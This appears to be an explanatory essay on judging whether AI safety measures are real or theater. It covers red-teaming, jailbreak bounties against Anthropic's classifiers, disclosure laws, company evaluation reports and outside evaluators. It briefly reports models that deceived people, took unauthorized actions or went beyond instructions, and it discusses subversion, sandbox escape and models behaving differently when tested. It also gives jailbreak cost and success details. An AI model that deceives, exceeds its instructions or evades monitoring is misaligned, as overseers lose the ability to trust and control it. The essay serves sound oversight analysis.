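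With safeguards: 5 − 2 = 3

If the safeguards add only 7 hours, the project still takes about 10 weeks and the model still causes nearly 18 additional successes, so an impressive increase in testing time can have little effect on the risk. A novice would probably need longer than an expert, and could lose more time if the developer banned their account. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the time lost to bans with a separate team and adding it to the total.

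The weakest part of this method is the estimate of how long people would keep trying, which has to come largely from expert judgment. But the method does require the developer to explain why a given amount of testing is enough.

### Is red-teaming itself theater?

Feffer and Sinha warned that red-teaming could become security theater, based on a review of six exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found that companies used "red-teaming" to describe very different activities. Some crowdsourced testers had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Testers with little time tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to produce.

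The companies also differed in what they disclosed, and only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behavior. Testers found problems in all six, but no company withheld its model as a result, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the problems. The research papers were skewed toward harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Sixty-nine of the 104 dealt only with those, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data.

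The testing itself isn't theater. In every exercise, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but finding that behavior doesn't fix it.

Feffer and Sinha proposed a list of questions for anyone who runs or reads about such an exercise:

- **Before:** Which version of the model will the team test, and with which safeguards? What threat does the test cover, and what would count as success?
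- **During:** Who are the testers, and what might they overlook? Do their time, computing power and access match those of a real attacker?
- **After:** Who can read the results? What did the exercise cost? How will the developer check that its fixes work?

The last question is the most useful for recognizing a cosmetic safeguard, and it was the one that the six exercises answered worst.

The evidence has improved since then, at least for some models. Developers have published tests that state the hours, payments and criteria for success, and the UK institute has tested safeguards for several companies. Outsiders can also compare models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under the same conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal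 jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to defeat. Overall, the costs differed more than a hundredfold, which readers could not learn from a company's bare statement that it had red-teamed its model.

### Constitutional Classifiers

One of the best-documented safeguards is a pair of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. This list is called a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

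A language model used the rules to write many harmless and harmful conversations, and the researchers trained the two filters on these. One filter checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.

Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack a prototype. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, the most successful participant got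 answers to six questions across all their reports.

This test had a stated threat, a comparison with an unguarded model, informed testers and a lot of effort. But the prototype did badly on wrongful refusals, rejecting about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the share of refused requests by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing power than the model alone. In automated tests, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. However, the participants had spent their thousands of hours testing the prototype and had not attacked the version with the low refusal rate.

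In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't repair the filters during the test. Anthropic published the result, which still shows that the safeguard could fail.

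Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected that the first bounty asked only for a universal jailbreak, although one that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable, detailed help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is:

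0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

This is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the worst case, but it holds only if the steps are independent and partial answers don't help. An attacker who already knew most of the steps might need only one answer, so Willison's objection applies more strongly to skilled attackers.

The bounty also exposed a fault that testing the filters alone would have missed. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in how Anthropic had connected the filters to the model. Users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer.

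*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the request. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent to a stronger filter. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

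Cunningham and colleagues report that this was the lowest rate of any system they tested, but it is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. Testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design, a rate that would produce about 3.7 in 198,000. If the new system were no better than the old one, testers would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time, assuming that discoveries are independent. The improvement is likely but not certain, especially since the bounty's payments and questions also changed between tests.

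Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system either, but experts outside the bounty program found some with substantial effort and automated tools. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, although government institutes and FAR.AI tested various versions of the system.

The low refusal rate can also hide wrongful refusals of chemistry questions, because it is an average over all traffic and most users never ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that the practical version of the original filters had a more noticeable effect on harmless chemistry questions. A developer should therefore report wrongful refusals separately for the people most likely to get them, such as chemistry students.

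### When is a partial safeguard worth having?

No published safeguard stops every attack, so developers usually combine several. Sharma and colleagues tested how much each safeguard added, using a sample of prompts from their first bounty. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of the prompts, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14 percent. Adding a filter on requests lowered the rate to 2 percent, and a filter on answers then cut it by another three-quarters, to 0.5 percent.

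Another safeguard helps most if it misses different attacks from the existing ones. Two filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks will together miss 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that mistakes were more independent between the check of the model's internal activity and a separate filter than between two separate filters. Combining the check with a filter worked better than a more expensive pair of filters.

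Some layers limit how long an attack stays useful. Clymer and colleagues' example includes identity checks, bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and daily updates that block newly discovered ones. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find is a much smaller problem if it stops working the next day than if people can share it for months.

Safeguards such as filters and trained refusals depend on the developer's control of the system. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can switch off its filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded. A filter that protects an online service may add almost no protection to the same model once its weights are public.

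The UK institute also defends imperfect safeguards as a way to gain time. A model with a given ability becomes cheaper to build every year, so one without safeguards will probably become available eventually. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay this, but the delay does little good unless governments and others use it to prepare.

A weak filter is usually worth having if the company would have released the same model anyway and the filter rarely refuses harmless requests. The company needs much stronger evidence that the filter works if it uses the filter to justify releasing a more dangerous model. In the invented table, the large model with filter 1 gave 600 dangerous answers, 15 times as many as the small model with no filter.

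## What must a company disclose for its safety measures to be checked?

Outsiders usually can't switch a safeguard off as the developer can, so they have only the guarded model and whatever the company publishes. To check a safety measure, which is unproven without this information, they need to know which risk it should reduce, how the company tested it, how the results compare with those without the measure, what the tests left out, and whether anyone independent had enough access to confirm the results.

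### What outsiders can verify

Most leading developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, when they release a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has 70 pages before its chapter on the most dangerous abilities. It covers jailbreaks, deception and attempts to evade monitoring, and includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a firm that looks for hidden misbehavior in models. A reader can rerun a public benchmark on the released model and compare the scores. But outsiders can't repeat one of the card's tests, which simulates OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, because they don't have the necessary records.

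A safety case, the structured argument described earlier, lets outsiders look for gaps in the reasoning even when they can't see the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI. They concern subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developers:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
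3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends partly on the fourth. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a log with no incidents is weak evidence that none occurred, and a reader can see this without access to the log.

Checklists make omissions easier to find. McCaslin and colleagues proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), with 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They cover, for example, how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers drew out the model's abilities and how well people did on the same questions. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar format for outside evaluators, who would state who they are, what they examined and what access they had. A report can satisfy either checklist and still contain wrong numbers, so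 reviewers still need to read the evidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some disclosure, mainly from companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

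The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of these models, and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code normally requires independent outside testing, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The EU therefore gives its regulator more to check than California does, but makes less information public.

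| Format | Method | Results | Limits | Independent access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer decides, within the law | The developer decides, within the law | The developer decides | Optional |
| Safety case | An argument for each claim | Evidence for each claim | The use and conditions the argument covers | Optional |
| STREAM | How the test works and relates to the threat | Scores and comparisons | How the developer interprets the results | None provided |
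| Audit card | The evaluation's scope and method | Not its main subject | Safeguards on the process and any review | The evaluator states its access |
| SB 53 | Public framework and summaries | Public summaries | Redactions, with reasons where possible | The developer states any outside role but need not have one |
| EU code | Detailed report to the AI Office | Report to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | Assumptions and uncertainties go to the AI Office | Normally required |
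| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Apollo publishes it | Apollo publishes conclusions, possibly with redactions | Apollo lists questions it could not assess | Selected models, records and staff |

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposes stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators would also work inside each company to confirm that its safety practices operate as it describes them. This last requirement matters most for detecting theater, since none of the public documents in the table can show that a company does what it wrote.

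### Do company reports support their claims?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The companies presented test results as evidence that their models weren't too dangerous, but the models often did well on the tests. The companies usually didn't explain why such results indicated safety, especially for biological and cyber threats.

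For example, in its report on o3, a 2025 model, OpenAI placed its models "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have crossed the company's high-risk threshold. OpenAI gave the results of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that the test was nearly too easy to be useful.

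OpenAI didn't explain how it concluded that o3 was still below the threshold, or which results would have changed that conclusion. It may have had a good reason, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than guiding a novice through it. But without this information, readers can't tell whether the judgment was careful or merely convenient.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models because their tests didn't draw out the models' full abilities. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but at least one of its tests seemed to leave much of the model's ability unused. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too few attempts. A company benefits from a low score on tests for dangerous abilities, so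 readers need to know how hard the testers tried to get a high one.

Some companies disclosed even less. Meta reported that it had not detected a "meaningful uplift" to malicious actors from Llama 3.1, which Bowen and colleagues criticized as vague. They recommend that companies at least disclose whether a model exceeded a danger threshold set in advance, and preferably publish the scores. Without the scores, reviewers can't tell how close a model came to the threshold. If the threshold is 60, models that score 10 and 59 both pass, but a small upgrade might push the second over it.

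Reports by outside evaluators have gaps too. *Audit Cards* found that most of the reports it examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. A report of no serious problem would be strong evidence from someone who spent a month with a model's training records, but not from someone who chatted with the model for an afternoon.

Standards such as STREAM make these reviews easier to repeat. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Those reports predate the standard, so their omissions don't break a commitment to follow it. Omissions in a report from late 2026 are harder to excuse, at least if the developer has accepted the standard.

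The companies have addressed some of these complaints. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on threat modeling, safeguards, and the tests used for each level of biological risk. This makes it easier to match a test to a conclusion, though the reader still has to judge whether the test supports it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic generally defends withholding some information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That can justify leaving out a question about making a weapon, but it rarely justifies leaving out why a given score means that a model is safe.

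### Khlaaf, Ajder and the missing error rate

Anthropic did not publicly release a model that could find security flaws, and Heidy Khlaaf and Henry Ajder disagreed about the company's claims for it. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that reprinted part of the exchange. She objected that Anthropic had given neither false-positive rates nor a comparison with existing automated security tools. She argued that keeping the model from the public served the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from checking its claims. Ajder, who advises on generative AI, did not consider it security theater and said the claims "appear to be substantial".

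Both could be right, because a claim can be substantial and still unproven. Withholding a model that finds security flaws keeps it away from attackers, which is a benefit if the model is as good as the company claims. But the company then needs to support its claim with more evidence, since few people can test it. Khlaaf objected partly because there wasn't even a limited release for independent evaluation, which would have exposed the model to far fewer people than a public release.

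Both missing numbers would be useful. To compare the model with existing tools, Anthropic could run it and a good fuzzer on the same code with the same budget, then count the flaws that only the model found. A false-positive rate would show how much of other people's time the findings took up, but only if Anthropic defined what it counted as a false positive.

A scanner's false-positive rate can depend heavily on what counts as a success. An Anthropic scanning service sent 45 reports to curl. By the maintainers' verdicts, the false-positive rate was about 9 percent if any real bug counts, and about 89 percent if only a vulnerability does. A company could truthfully publish the first figure in an announcement about vulnerabilities and still badly mislead readers.

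### Reviewing a six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main stated purpose, which was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

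A reviewer checking this could see very little beyond the announcement, because outsiders can't see Anthropic's original schedule or what its computers did in the meantime. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether this could be safetywashing. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

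Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. SB 53 makes that more likely because it protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. An invented delay could count as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company is therefore unlikely to make up a delay entirely, but it could truthfully report one that required little sacrifice, if the training run would have started late for other reasons.

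The six-week delay's effect on AI progress seems small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its other research.

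Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses each model that advances the frontier to improve the abilities of future models. The forecasters expect this wait to have a larger effect than the longer pretraining delay. They estimate that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait would recur with every such model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

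Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the forecast, because a delay can cost Anthropic much of its lead while barely changing when someone builds a dangerous model. The forecasters aren't neutral, since they want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable, though they called the essay a step in the right direction.

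The estimate of 2 to 3 days leaves out the benefit of the security and alignment work, which was the delay's stated purpose. Suppose thieves had a 4 percent chance of stealing the new model's weights without the extra security work and a 2 percent chance with it. The delay would have halved that risk even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. But if the security and alignment work achieved nothing, the 2 to 3 days would be most of the benefit.

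The delay is therefore unproven, but Anthropic could do a lot to change that before January. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic could publish as much of that standard as is safe, and have an outside evaluator confirm which parts it failed in November and check again before training starts. If Anthropic missed the standard and postponed training again, that would be good evidence that the standard mattered.

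Anthropic's earlier pause gave reviewers more to check. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Outsiders at least knew which failures the pause should address and could ask whether those failures happened again.

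### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI publicly confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

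If a company gives up a planned product because of its safety review, the review is unlikely to be theater. OpenAI's decision to do so also shows that a model could fail its tests. It doesn't show that the tests catch every dangerous model, or that the models that passed are safe.

Readers can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far short the model fell. The public also can't repeat the tests, because the model remains unpublished. In November, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2, a later release, with a section on one kind of deception. The most useful disclosure would be both models' results on the same tests, along with the score OpenAI required in each case. Readers could then see whether the company had fixed the problem or lowered the bar.

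Staff may still be able to use a model after the company shelves its release. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, so a reviewer should ask what access employees and their AI agents kept and how it was monitored.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model. Lifland agrees, but expects disputes over such decisions because the science of assessing these risks is still weak. Published scores and thresholds would at least make those disputes more specific.

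### Secrecy and confidential access

Some safety information is dangerous to publish because it could directly help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak, the exact rules of a filter, or a plan of the defenses around a model's weights. This is a bigger problem for models than for most software, because a developer can often fix a code flaw before describing it, but no published safeguard stops every attack on a model. Protecting commercial secrets is a weaker reason to withhold information, though a company has a legitimate interest in hiding its training methods from competitors.

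Much of what reviewers need would be of little use to an attacker, such as how many hours the testers worked, how many harmless requests a filter refused and which result would have stopped a release. Companies can usually publish this information and show the dangerous details only to evaluators who agree to keep them confidential.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

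Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, covers redactions in more detail. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Readers can therefore tell whether Apollo found no problem or couldn't answer the question publicly.

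Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and the risk depends partly on monitoring and procedures that nobody can examine by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such work, but the argument about procedures is hard to dispute. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes, closed environments that contain a model during research, among the company's safeguards. An evaluator inside the company could test whether a model can escape them.

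Confidential access works only if evaluators can see enough to check the safety measures. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and one other group but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. METR's first alignment assessment, for instance, covers a single large training run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which may make the models safer but gives the public less evidence.

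The evaluators also have to be independent. Under Anthropic's own criteria, they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR can publish unfavorable findings and has been open about these ties. But readers can't easily judge how much the ties affect a conclusion when the evidence behind it is secret.

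A second evaluator without those ties could repeat the most important tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If the law required companies to admit evaluators, as Amodei proposes, Anthropic could no longer end the access at will, but someone would still have to choose evaluators independent of the company.
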